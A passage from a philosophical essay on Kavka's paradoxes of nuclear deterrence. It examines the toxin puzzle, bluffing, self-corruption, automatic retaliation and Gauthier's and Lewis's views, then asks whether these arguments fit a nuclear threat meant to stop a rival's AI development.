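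N's leaders accept some risk of doing evil, but deterrers need not want to retaliate, so it doesn't follow that they want evil, either as an end or as a means.

Lewis points out that forming the intention might still be wrong because it is too risky, is unlikely to work, or damages relations between the two sides, or because there is a better way to dissuade the rival. Kavka's definition excludes most of these problems by stipulation, but a real government that justified the intention by its good effects would have to show that these problems were absent.

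### Why a good person cannot form the intention

Kavka's second paradox is that N's leaders cannot form the intention to retaliate if they are both rational and morally good. Suppose N's president knows that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she does not treat them as conclusive reasons for her, she is not morally good. If she does, but is still disposed to retaliate because some other motive is stronger, she is not rational. She can vow to retaliate, but in doing so she is only trying to form the intention.

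A vengeful president would have no such difficulty, because he would want to punish the attackers however much it harmed other people. Some people can therefore do the right thing here while good people can't, which contradicts the second bridge principle. Kavka calls this the Right-Good Principle: an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. It sounds odd to call an act "right" for someone who cannot do it, and in the 1987 version Kavka says instead that it would be right for people to form the intention "if they could".

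Kavka (1983) argued in *The Toxin Puzzle* that nobody can intend things at will, which would mean that the president can't simply decide to have the intention. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. An infallible brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

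You would happily be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Because you know this tonight, you can't intend to drink it. You also can't intend to drink it while planning to change your mind after midnight, because anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

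Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calculates what the intention would be worth if the test were imperfect. You say what you intend, and a lie detector judges whether you are telling the truth. It correctly recognises a true statement 90 per cent of the time and a lie 80 per cent of the time. Wapner puts the cost of the illness at $100,000 and assumes that anyone who intends to drink the toxin will do so. On average, the four options are worth:

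| What you intend | You tell the truth about it | You lie about it |
|---|---|---|
| To drink the toxin | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Not to drink it | $100,000 | $200,000 |

A person who intends to drink has a 90 per cent chance of the million, which is worth $900,000, or $800,000 after subtracting $100,000 for the illness. A person who falsely claims that intention gets the million only in the 20 per cent of cases where the detector misses the lie, so the lie is worth $200,000. The real intention is therefore worth $600,000 more, but a rational person can't form it and can do no better than lie and hope the detector misses it.

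In Kavka's view, this is because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not a command to oneself. We can't believe or intend something just because somebody would pay us to. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Similarly, N's president has an excellent reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention would prevent an attack. But that gives her no reason to retaliate once an attack has happened.

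The most popular reply is that drinking the toxin is rational because forming the intention to drink it was rational. David Gauthier defends a similar view of nuclear retaliation. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, considers a version of the reply in which forming the intention amounts to making yourself a promise. Levy answers that a promise made to yourself purely to get rich creates no moral obligation. Your past self already has what it wanted, and keeping the promise would only cause a day of pain. This seems right. People sometimes act against their own judgment, so some might manage to intend to drink the toxin, but Kavka's claim is only about people who remain fully rational.

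### Becoming worse on purpose

The president of N can't form the intention as she is, but she may be able to change herself. Strategists had already suggested that a defender could make a threat more credible by handing control of the retaliation to people known to be vengeful, or to a machine. Kavka adds that a defender could hand control to her own future self. She might go through a re-education programme in the hope of caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college, hoping to pick up the other students' habits. If the stakes are high enough, his moral assumption implies that she should try. The third paradox is therefore that it can be right for a rational and good person to try to corrupt herself.

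One objection is that she would probably fail to acquire the intention, so she would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that she can try and keep the bluff as a fallback. With so much at stake, even a small chance of acquiring the real intention is worth having. The objection also does not apply to leaders who are already corrupt enough to have the intention. In their case, the paradox is that it can be wrong for a partly corrupt person to reform, if reform would remove the intention that prevents the disaster. Kavka suggests that the nuclear powers of his time might be examples.

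Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because anyone justified in making the sacrifice would be keeping their integrity. Kavka answers that this would be true if people could lose their virtue only by doing wrong, but that they can also lose it through a process they had good reason to start.

The idea is still hard to accept, because it contradicts a third bridge principle, the Virtue Preservation Principle, which says that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous. Kavka illustrates our mixed feelings with three people in N's position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, which may make us suspect that he cares too much about his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting himself, and we may wonder how good he was to begin with. We tend to most admire the third, who sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails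 because his virtue is too ingrained.

The philosopher Stanley Benn objected that deterrence does violence to the moral natures of the leaders who run it. McMahan found it bizarre to treat those leaders as its victims, when the people in most danger are those who would die if it failed. The corruption of a few officials does seem much less bad than millions of deaths. But their corruption also endangers other people. A president who has taught herself to prefer revenge to innocent lives may act on that preference in a crisis unrelated to the original threat. Anyone deciding whether she should corrupt herself would have to consider that risk too.

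### The utilitarian and Kantian escapes

Kavka thought that a strict act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its results alone, could calmly accept all three paradoxes and give up the bridge principles. She would not be surprised that the most useful act might be to acquire a harmful intention or to stop being a utilitarian. A rule-utilitarian, who judges acts by whether they follow the most useful set of rules, has a harder time. If her rules include Kavka's assumption about very high stakes, the paradoxes return. If they don't, her system gives too little weight to the results of momentous acts.

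An extreme Kantian believes that only a person's character and will matter morally. She has strict duties to preserve her own virtue and not to deliberately impose serious harms or risks on innocent people. She therefore rejects Kavka's assumption and the three paradoxes that depend on it.

Kavka considered both positions too one-sided to represent what most of us believe. The extreme Kantian ignores that an act's effect on human happiness often matters and is sometimes decisive. The act-utilitarian cares too little about what kind of person someone is. Most people want a morality that respects both concerns. They also assume that a good person can always do the right thing for the right reasons, but this assumption fails in N's situation.

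*A New Paradox of Deterrence* (1998), an essay in a volume honouring Kavka, describes him as concluding that none of the three bridge principles is universally true. Kavka is more hesitant in the 1978 paper. He suggests that the Wrongful Intentions Principle, taken on its own, needs an exception, but admits at the end that he sees no entirely satisfactory way out.

### Kavka's answers to his critics

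By 1987 Kavka was more confident about the first paradox. In a new chapter, he argued that his critics had missed what was special about N's intention. Douglas Lackey had asked whether a man who will almost certainly never meet a member of some minority may intend to spit in the face of any he does meet. Plainly he may not, but unlike N's intention, his doesn't prevent anything, so Kavka changes the case. Suppose the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him, and only his known intention to spit keeps the minority's members away. Kavka thinks the intention would then be permissible.

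James Sterba gives the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The threat will probably work, but it is still wrong. Kavka replies that the gunman is not preventing an injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an operation to save his child's life, it would no longer be clear that his intention was wrong.

These replies show that the critics' examples were too simple, but they don't prove that N may intend to retaliate. The man intends to wrong innocent people, but only by spitting on them, while the gunman intends to kill a thief, who isn't innocent. N intends to kill millions of innocent people, which is graver than either.

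Kavka also answers Dworkin, who had compared a shield that returns missiles to their launch sites with a device that redirects them onto cities. Kavka grants that the owner of the second device may have worse values, but denies that this makes using it wrong. He argues that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure passers-by. But you would be delighted to find the street empty, so by Dworkin's test throwing the dynamite is like using the shield, and the example does not refute Dworkin's distinction.

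Kavka concluded that the Wrongful Intentions Principle should not apply to "problematic intentions", which would be bad to carry out but whose autonomous effects make them good overall. He also changed the wording of the principle from its 1978 version, which banned *intending* to do wrong, to a ban on *forming* an intention to do wrong. This let him concede that there is something wrong with the intention, and with the character of anyone who has it, while denying that forming it is always wrong. The concession makes his position easier to accept, but it removes only the first paradox. He still found it hard to believe that virtue could prevent someone from acting rightly, or that morality could require people to corrupt themselves.

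### Intending to deter and intending to retaliate

Pustoszkin's recent *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych* (The ethics of nuclear deterrence and the rationality of conditional intentions) tries to dissolve the first paradox while keeping the Wrongful Intentions Principle and all of Kavka's definition. It separates the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate and assumes that every intention inherits the moral status of the act intended. The intention to deter an attack is therefore good, because deterring one is good, while the intention to retaliate is bad, because retaliating is bad. On this view, a leader can adopt a policy of deterrence and remain both rational and moral. The leader can sensibly adopt the policy without ever retaliating, just as someone who buys a theatre ticket and later decides not to go was not irrational to buy it.

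The distinction is sound, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because a leader who intends to deter must also choose a means. Pustoszkin lists three: bluffing, intending to retaliate, and an unsettled state in which the leader intends to form the intention to retaliate and is outwardly ready, but has not decided whether to give the order. Pustoszkin says that a leader who intends to retaliate from the start is neither moral nor rational. That leaves bluffing and indecision, but in a Special Deterrent Situation the leader probably has to intend retaliation to prevent the attack. If indecision would deter the rival, N was never in such a situation. Otherwise, the paradox remains, because the good intention to deter still requires the bad intention to retaliate.

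Pustoszkin also considers leaders who are undecided about retaliating but train their subordinates to intend it, because the subordinates' readiness makes the threat believable. Kenny had the same worry about missile crews. Pustoszkin thinks these leaders do wrong by deliberately corrupting the people under them, though probably less wrong than if they firmly intended to retaliate, since only the leaders can give the order.

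## Can the threat be made without the wrongful intention?

Kavka's paradoxes arise only if the rival can't be stopped without a real intention to retaliate. A government may have other options. Lewis mentions pretending to have the intention, making retaliation automatic, letting the rival fear an outburst of rage, and leaving everyone unsure what would happen. The philosopher David Gauthier instead defended the intention, arguing that carrying it out would be rational, so a leader who formed it would not be planning to do something she ought not to do.

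### Bluffing

People who object to nuclear threats may believe that it is wrong to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out, or that it is wrong to intend such an act. A bluff violates only the first principle. McMahan accepts a moral presumption against deceit, but thinks it would be absurd to condemn a policy of nuclear deterrence for deceiving the enemy. The law professors Finkelstein and Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (2008), discuss a homeowner who threatens to shoot a thief unless he drops the television. They think the homeowner may certainly make this threat if he is bluffing, even though he may not normally kill anyone just to protect property.

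Dishonesty is therefore a weak objection to a nuclear bluff, but a government may not be able to bluff at all. Clark, in *The Paradox of Deterrence*, thinks a bluff would probably fail in a democracy, presumably because too many people would have to keep the secret. If a government did keep it, outsiders could not tell that the threat was a bluff. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, a 1962 article in the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*, made this point early in the debate. It agreed with Kenny that critics had not quite refuted the theory that deterrence was a bluff, and added that it was very difficult to prove that Western governments had an immoral intention.

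*Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, is the fullest attempt to prove that the threat requires the wrongful intention. It starts with what governments had announced. The Western nuclear powers threatened to destroy Soviet cities in exchange for their own ("city swapping") and to devastate Soviet society if all was lost ("final retaliation"). Only the French openly said that they threatened populations. According to Ruston's review (1988), Finnis and his co-authors dismissed the softer British and American wording as evasion. Washington, for example, said that it did not target civilians "as such".

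Their main argument is that deterrence is a "social act". Hanink explains in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* that tens of thousands of people have to get the forces ready, and many more have to back the policy politically. A few people at the top might be bluffing, but the rest cannot be. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, Grisez (1982) had already considered whether President Reagan and a few advisers might have secretly resolved never to fire. Grisez thought this would be sensible and to their personal credit, but would not change the public policy, because the weapons deter only if the country seems resolved to use them. The policy would still commit the country to killing millions of innocent people, and those who kept it going would share in that commitment.

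An obvious objection is that a country has no mind. If the only person who can order a launch has resolved not to, it is hard to see who intends the massacre, because the officers, who intend to fire if ordered, will never receive the order.

The argument can still hold without a national mind, however. A bluffing president depends on officers who are not bluffing, because their readiness makes his bluff believable. He has them trained to destroy cities on command and replaces any who refuse, so he is deliberately getting other people to intend something he thinks wrong. Pustoszkin made the same complaint about undecided leaders, and it applies at least as well to leaders who have decided. Getting others to intend a massacre is much less bad than killing anyone. Someone who weighs consequences might accept it to keep the peace, but Kenny, who thinks the willingness to massacre is absolutely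 wrong, could hardly approve of instilling it in others. The bluff is also less safe than it looks, because if the president dies in the first attack, the decision may pass to someone who never knew he was bluffing.

McMahan adds that the mere possibility of a bluff can't justify an actual policy. Somebody has to have reason to believe the government is bluffing, and he saw no sign that moral scruples had led Reagan to bluff or to remain undecided. Voters are in the same position, so they have to judge the threat they can see.

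Finnis, Boyle and Grisez concluded that the West must disarm at once, even unilaterally, though they expected this to lead to Soviet domination. They held that the duty to defend democracy did not permit every means of defending it. According to Hanink, they compared it to the duty to care for the sick, which does not allow doctors to take a healthy person's kidneys. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, a hostile review, objected that American disarmament might also lead to a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and China. It also doubted that threats to civilians restrained Soviet leaders, arguing that they had often sacrificed their own people and cared more about the forces that kept them in power.

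If the second objection is right, deterrence does not require an intention to kill civilians. Grisez replied to this kind of argument that even if every warhead were aimed at a military target, the deaths of millions of innocent people would be an essential part of the harm threatened. But his reply depends on the enemy's leaders caring about those deaths. If they don't, the deaths add nothing to the threat, and it is harder to call them part of the plan.

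### Leaving the decision open

A government might keep its weapons without deciding whether to use them. It would then have no intention to retaliate and, unlike a bluffer, no secret decision against retaliating that spies could discover.

Kenny explains why deterrence does not logically require retaliation. A deterrent works by giving the enemy a reason not to attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the deterrent has failed, and firing back can't make it succeed. A state could therefore deter with missiles it was determined never to fire. Several Catholic bishops took a position close to this, accepting that a state may possess nuclear weapons but condemning their use. Kenny objects that if the state announces it will never fire, the weapons may no longer frighten anyone. Staying undecided seems to avoid this problem, because the government has no such decision to announce.

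Lewis was confident that uncertainty would be frightening enough to deter. The enemy can't know what the owners of a large arsenal intend, or rule out that in anger they would do something worse than they had planned. He pointed out that in the late 1940s a far smaller American arsenal had seemed a convincing deterrent to Stalin, and he saw no reason to think Stalin's successors were bolder.

Kenny and McMahan objected that leaders who have not ruled out a massacre may end up committing one. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez denied that a nuclear power could really be undecided. According to Hanink, they thought that so much preparation went far beyond mere possession and encouraged a fixed intention. Grisez added that the idea of a deterrent without threats might have helped if someone had suggested it before the United States adopted an explicit threat, but that anyone who suggests it now has to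 explain how to get from one policy to the other.

Lewis would reply that plans are poor evidence of intentions. The American war plan did include "massive attack options", but he supposed that officials had told the planners to produce too many options rather than too few. He may be right about presidents, who can ignore a plan until they need it, but his reply is less convincing for the crews, who rehearse it. A president can be truly undecided only if his subordinates are ready to act on either decision, so being undecided raises the same problem with subordinates as bluffing.

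### Handing retaliation to a machine or to vengeful people

Suppose a government builds a device that will fire automatically if the enemy attacks. Nobody then has to intend to retaliate, because nobody will have to decide whether to. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) imagines a president locked into an exoskeleton that will force his finger onto the button. When it does, he will not be acting, so MacIntosh thinks only the earlier decision to lock himself in has to be rational.

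The philosopher Larry Alexander defended such devices with an example that Finkelstein and Katz retell. Suppose you store your valuables on a dangerous mountaintop, and a thief tells you he will reach them or die trying. You have no duty to move them somewhere safer. Alexander saw no moral difference between the mountain and a spring gun, a trap that shoots intruders automatically, as long as thieves know it is there.

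Even if this is right about burglars, it does not apply to cities. A thief chooses to face the danger and can avoid it by staying at home. A nuclear device is more like a spring gun aimed at the thief's children, because most of the people it would kill have made no such choice and can't call off their government's attack.

Criminal law also suggests where the wrong lies. Finkelstein and Katz discuss people who arrange in advance to lose control of themselves, such as a man who has himself hypnotised so that he will murder his wife in a trance. On the traditional view, he is guilty because of what he did while still in control, and after that he is like a bullet in flight. Finkelstein and Katz find problems with this view, especially for crimes such as burglary, which requires entering a building, because visiting a hypnotist doesn't meet that requirement. They find the view most persuasive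 for killings.

A government that arms a retaliation machine also starts a process that may kill people without any further choice on its part. Unlike the husband, the government hopes nobody will die, but Grisez's terrorist hopes so too. He carries a bomb, hopes the authorities will give in, and is prepared to kill if they don't. Grisez calls him morally a murderer even if the bomb never goes off.

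The machine therefore moves the wrong to an earlier act, and in one way it makes matters worse. A president who merely intends to retaliate will carry out that terrible act only if deterrence fails, and may relent even then. But a government that relies on the machine has to take the questionable step of arming it whether or not deterrence fails.

Giving control to vengeful people raises a different problem. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) describes a woman, Smith, who knows that a certain kind of attack on her would make her psychotic, with disastrous results for her attackers. She could have treatment but refuses it because her condition keeps attackers away. Kroon thinks Smith is perfectly rational, and grants that she doesn't intend the violence in the way a deterrer intends retaliation.

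A government that leaves its missiles with people who would lash out resembles Smith, except that it relies on other people's dispositions. Those people intend to retaliate, and the government selected them for it. Lewis was unusually gentle about vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from love of one's country. But he could not excuse nuclear vengeance on the Soviet Union, because it would fall mostly on people who obeyed their rulers out of fear and were victims of the same enemy. His objection applies equally when a government leaves the revenge to others.

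### Gauthier and Lewis

In 1984 Gauthier proposed to judge an act by the intention behind it. In MacIntosh's summary, an intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and an act is rational if it was rational to intend it. If an attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, and intending to retaliate makes an attack far less likely, forming that intention clearly has better expected results than not forming it. If the enemy attacks anyway, Gauthier's rule implies that retaliating is rational too, although it doubles the number of deaths.

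Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions" it requires. Lewis questioned this because forming the intention and retaliating are separate acts. He thought one should form the intention but not retaliate, and that it was merely sad that the intention might lead to retaliation. Levy similarly objects that Gauthier never rules out that it is sometimes rational to make oneself act irrationally.

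Lewis saw that his answer might seem too quick, because the same person performs both acts. A missile officer in such a case has protected his country in the best way possible and is also ready to commit a massacre. Lewis calls him a strange mixture of good and evil and declines to give an overall verdict, since only a Last Judge who had to send the whole man to Heaven or Hell would need one.

A footnote in Lewis's paper gives Gauthier a better argument. A president can't acquire an intention just by saying "I shall." She would need some desire that would move her to retaliate. But if she has that desire, retaliating will satisfy it and so will be rational after all. Lewis replies that retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with everything else she wants.

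Gauthier later gave up his view of threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to act on an intention only if doing so still leaves you better off than if you had never formed it. Promises can pass this test. If a farmer gets help with his harvest by promising to help his neighbour next week, keeping the promise takes him a day's work, but he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. Retaliation fails because it leaves 200 million people dead, whereas an attack on a country that had made no threat would have killed 100 million. Some intentions that sound like promises also fail. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a partner will be 80 per cent likely to cooperate with you if you commit yourself to cooperating whatever he does. One time in five, you would have to cooperate with someone who had cheated you, so the commitment fails Gauthier's test.

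Gauthier thus ended up with a view close to Kavka's. As Kroon quotes him, he held that a rational person can't intend to do something she believes she will have no reason to do, even if she would benefit from intending it.

MacIntosh thinks both of Gauthier's theories fail. Once the enemy has made up his mind, the intention to retaliate has done all the good it can. A leader who follows the first theory would then do better to go back to judging acts by their results, and an enemy can foresee this. The second theory's recommendations conflict. Under it, a leader should do whatever will make her life go better, which could include having herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. But under the same theory, she should not have the intention that the brainwashing would give her.

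MacIntosh's own solution is for the leader to change what she wants before she forms the intention. At first she wants as little harm as possible. She then comes to make an exception for the harm of carrying out a threat that she had to make to prevent greater harm. If the enemy attacks, retaliation serves the desires she now has, and she has no reason to go back to the old ones. He thinks a fully rational person would need no drug or hypnotist to make this change, because her desires would adjust by themselves, as her beliefs do when she sees new evidence. He says she need not have become "a total monster", because she still dislikes every other kind of harm.

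This is more coherent than either of Gauthier's theories, but it helps less with the moral problem than it seems. MacIntosh measures rationality by whatever desires the agent has at the time. Lewis had argued that what is rational and what is right coincide when a person's aims are morally good and urgent enough. After MacIntosh's change, the leader's aims are no longer good, since she now wants millions to die if her threat fails. MacIntosh has shown at most that she could retaliate without being irrational. Morally, she has done what Kavka called corrupting herself.

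### From a permissible threat to a permissible attack

Finkelstein and Katz reach Gauthier's original conclusion by another route, which they call bootstrapping. They start from the idea that people may threaten more than they may do. Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999) gives the example of a commander who threatens disproportionate retaliation. The two then argue that if the homeowner may sincerely threaten to shoot, he may install a spring gun to make the threat believable. And if he may let a spring gun shoot the thief, it is hard to see why he may not pull the trigger himself. He now seems to have a right to kill to protect a television, which everyone denied at the start.

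The two lawyers consider rejecting each step, and the last is the most promising one to reject. Installing a spring gun and threatening trespassers with it are a single act, which its likely benefits can justify. A person who pulls the trigger himself performs a second act, and by then the threat has failed and there is nothing left to gain. The lawyers answer that a person can make himself almost as automatic as a spring gun by steeling himself and refusing to reconsider. They are inclined to accept the conclusion, and they extend it to nuclear retaliation, but only if the threat and follow-through together are proportionate to what they protect, which rules out threatening a nuclear strike to keep trespassers off a lawn.

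Their answer underrates the difference between a man and a gun. A man who refuses to reconsider could still stop, and his refusal is something he does at that moment, facing the thief. The proportionality test is also incomplete because it compares the harm with the interest at stake but ignores who suffers the harm. Dworkin ruled out threats against an aggressor's civilians because of who would suffer.

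### Lewis's doubts about real deterrence

Lewis defended the paradox against Gauthier but called its application to American policy "completely bogus". He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. Christians need not decide whether accepting would make you a hero or a damned soul, because they don't believe the Devil has salvation to give. Lewis thought it just as preposterous that a president could know, after a nuclear attack, that nothing was left but revenge.

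The president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how many of his people would survive, what the enemy still had in reserve, or whether surrender was the best hope. A counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war, but it might also provoke another attack or kill huge numbers of people in vain. Lewis thought that launching one might be right, as far as any choice could be in such a desperate position. He hoped and believed that American forces intended to retaliate only if it would be right and only as much as would be right. That intention is not wrongful, and he thought it would terrify any enemy.

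Kavka and Kenny suggested to Lewis that behind this threat there must be a worse one, to answer an all-out attack on cities by attacking cities in return. Lewis agreed that such a reply could only be vengeance. But he denied that anyone would recognise an attack as all-out, and he did not think deterrence needed this second threat. If American officers did intend useless slaughter, he wrote, they were wicked and dangerous and should lose their posts at once.

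Kroon thinks Lewis was wrong about the facts, because real governments did adopt the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort. Official estimates also pose a problem for Lewis. Hanink reports that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez cite official figures of between 55 and 110 million immediate deaths from a major American attack on Soviet nuclear forces and other military and economic targets. A counterattack with a useful purpose might therefore kill about as many people as one without. Lewis argues persuasively that a president would be uncertain, but uncertainty about whether an attack would do any good is a weak reason for killing on that scale.

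### What each way out costs when the threat is about AI

A's leaders could try to frighten B into abandoning its system by bluffing, without intending anything they think wrong. But if B finishes the system anyway, the whole world will see them do nothing. Other rivals may then doubt A's promise to answer a nuclear attack, which would weaken its ordinary deterrent. A also needs B's leaders to believe its warnings about AI, since those warnings alone might persuade them to stop. They are less likely to believe a government known to bluff about its missiles.

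Remaining undecided would require less of A, but it would probably not work. An attacker already knows that a country may fire back if its cities are attacked, but hardly anyone expects a country to fire nuclear weapons because a foreign laboratory has finished training an AI system. To frighten B at all, A would have to say what it would retaliate for and sound as if it had already decided to do it.

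A retaliation machine needs something to detect, and completing an AI system may leave no visible trace. The designers would have to choose a substitute, such as the amount of computation used in training, and the machine might then destroy cities because of a faulty measurement or a harmless system. A's leaders would also be putting nuclear weapons under the control of an automated system that nobody could stop, even though they made the threat because they feared such systems.

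Relying on vengeful people would also be difficult because A would need officers who were ready to kill millions before anyone in their own country had died. Many officers might want to avenge their dead families, but to find people willing to launch in this case, A would have to look for those with extreme views about AI. Those people would still control the missiles during every other crisis.

Gauthier's original view, and MacIntosh's revision of it, would let A's leaders make the threat sincerely, but if the threat fails, they will think it rational to destroy B. MacIntosh allows one exception, for an enemy whom the threat could never have made less likely to act. B's leaders might be like that if they thought A's fears absurd, or feared losing the race for AI more than losing their cities. After B had defied them, A's leaders would have to work out which kind of enemy they faced.

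Lewis's policy of retaliating only when it might do some good would replace A's threat of punishment with a threat of denial. A's leaders might not know whether B's system was finished or had already spread to other computers, so a strike might still stop it. But this would be a reason to hit the data centre, probably with conventional weapons, and no reason to hit B's cities.

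## Does a threat against AI development fit Kavka's paradox?

A's punishment threat raises Kavka's paradox only if A's leaders are in what Kavka calls a Special Deterrent Situation. Kavka had in mind a rival who might attack, and the strategists who debate AI deterrence do not use his conditions for such a situation. Applying those conditions to AI therefore extends his argument in a way that neither he nor the strategists have endorsed.

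Kavka requires leaders to be correct, as well as reasonable, in believing that his conditions hold. Cold War leaders could be wrong about whether the other side would attack, but nobody doubted that a nuclear attack would be a catastrophe. A's leaders, by contrast, could be wrong about whether B's system would cause harm at all. If it would have been harmless, A was never in a Special Deterrent Situation, however strong its evidence seemed, unless exposing people to the risk counts as a grave harm in itself.

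### Whether only a sincere nuclear threat would do

Kavka requires that a real intention to harm innocent people is probably necessary to prevent the offence. That is hard to believe while A has gentler methods left to try, such as sabotage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should seek a mutual deal by threatening throttling rather than force. Two RAND Corporation publications suggest ways to promote stability without threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does nearly all intellectual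 work at least as well as people.) Diplomacy has also begun. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

Nobody knows whether any of these would stop a determined builder. A nuclear threat is more plausibly necessary late in a crisis, after B has refused to negotiate, survived sabotage and hidden its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, which would leave a saboteur with little to hit. But if A waits until late in the crisis to make the threat, B will have spent a fortune and may be close to finishing, so it will be least willing to give up and the threat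 will be less likely to work.

Sincerity would also help A less than it helps N. N needed a real intention because spies would expose a bluff. B's leaders might take even a sincere threat for a bluff, because A has so much to lose by carrying it out. N would retaliate after an attack had destroyed it, whereas A would fire first, with its own cities intact, and B could fire back if it had nuclear weapons. B's leaders might also doubt A if it had made empty threats before. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might wrongly dismiss a Chinese threat to attack its AI projects.

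### Demanding that work stop

The intention must also be very likely to succeed. In the Cold War, each superpower demanded only that the other not attack. A rival can comply with that demand by doing nothing, and can say that it never meant to attack anyway. It is harder to make someone act, or stop what they are doing, by threatening them, which Schelling called "compellence". A would have to set a deadline, because B could otherwise keep working while it negotiated. B would have to shut down a costly project in front of its own public and the rest of the world, and trust that A would not come back with another demand.

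AI companies have already begun the work that A would most want to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, and they say most of the leading companies are planning for it. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". As a warning, the essay *Please Don’t Win the AI Race* imagines a future in which, after years of racing, the United States tells China to accept a moratorium or suffer a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In that scenario, persuading China to give up its hard-won lead already looks impossible.

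Iran's nuclear programme offers some evidence of how governments respond to coercion, since Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American efforts to stop it. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities, and to coerce it into negotiating the programme away, have not succeeded so far. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If B believed a nuclear threat, it would be far more frightening than those efforts, but one country's resistance to bombing suggests that governments will suffer a great deal to keep a project they value.

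Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. These are one analyst's guesses, and they mostly concern sabotage. A nuclear threat might make the United States more likely to back down but would be harder for China to make convincingly. Still, 25 per cent is far below the "very likely" that Kavka requires.

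The threat would also have to keep working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. If a threat had, say, a 95 per cent chance of holding each year, its chance of holding for twenty years would be only 36 per cent. Cold War deterrence also had to last for decades, but it did not face a growing number of countries able to do what it prohibited, at a cost that fell every year.

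### Red lines

A nuclear attack is a single event that everyone can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list this first among seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and that AI deterrence lacks or may lack. AI improves gradually, so a builder can add some chips and then do a slightly larger training run ("salami slicing") without ever taking a step that seems worth a war. Rivals may not even see the steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that deterrence depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. Even releasing a dangerous system may not cause harm immediately. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while the harm she expects from AI comes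 later, when people use released models maliciously.

Hendrycks and Khoja give two answers. The first is that recursion is a recognisable red line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. The second is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The law relies on vague words such as "reasonable", and states can clarify what they will tolerate by talking to each other or by small acts of sabotage. Delaney adds that nobody has specified what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

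These answers work well for sabotage, where a state can start small and correct its mistakes, but much less well for a punishment threat. A cannot destroy part of a city to check whether B understood the warning. If the line is vague, B may cross it without knowing, and A's leaders will have to decide whether an ambiguous event warrants killing millions of people.

A precise red line can fail in a different way, by not matching the danger it stands for. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over whether red lines for automated research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. A limit on computation, for example, might block a safe system and allow a dangerous one.

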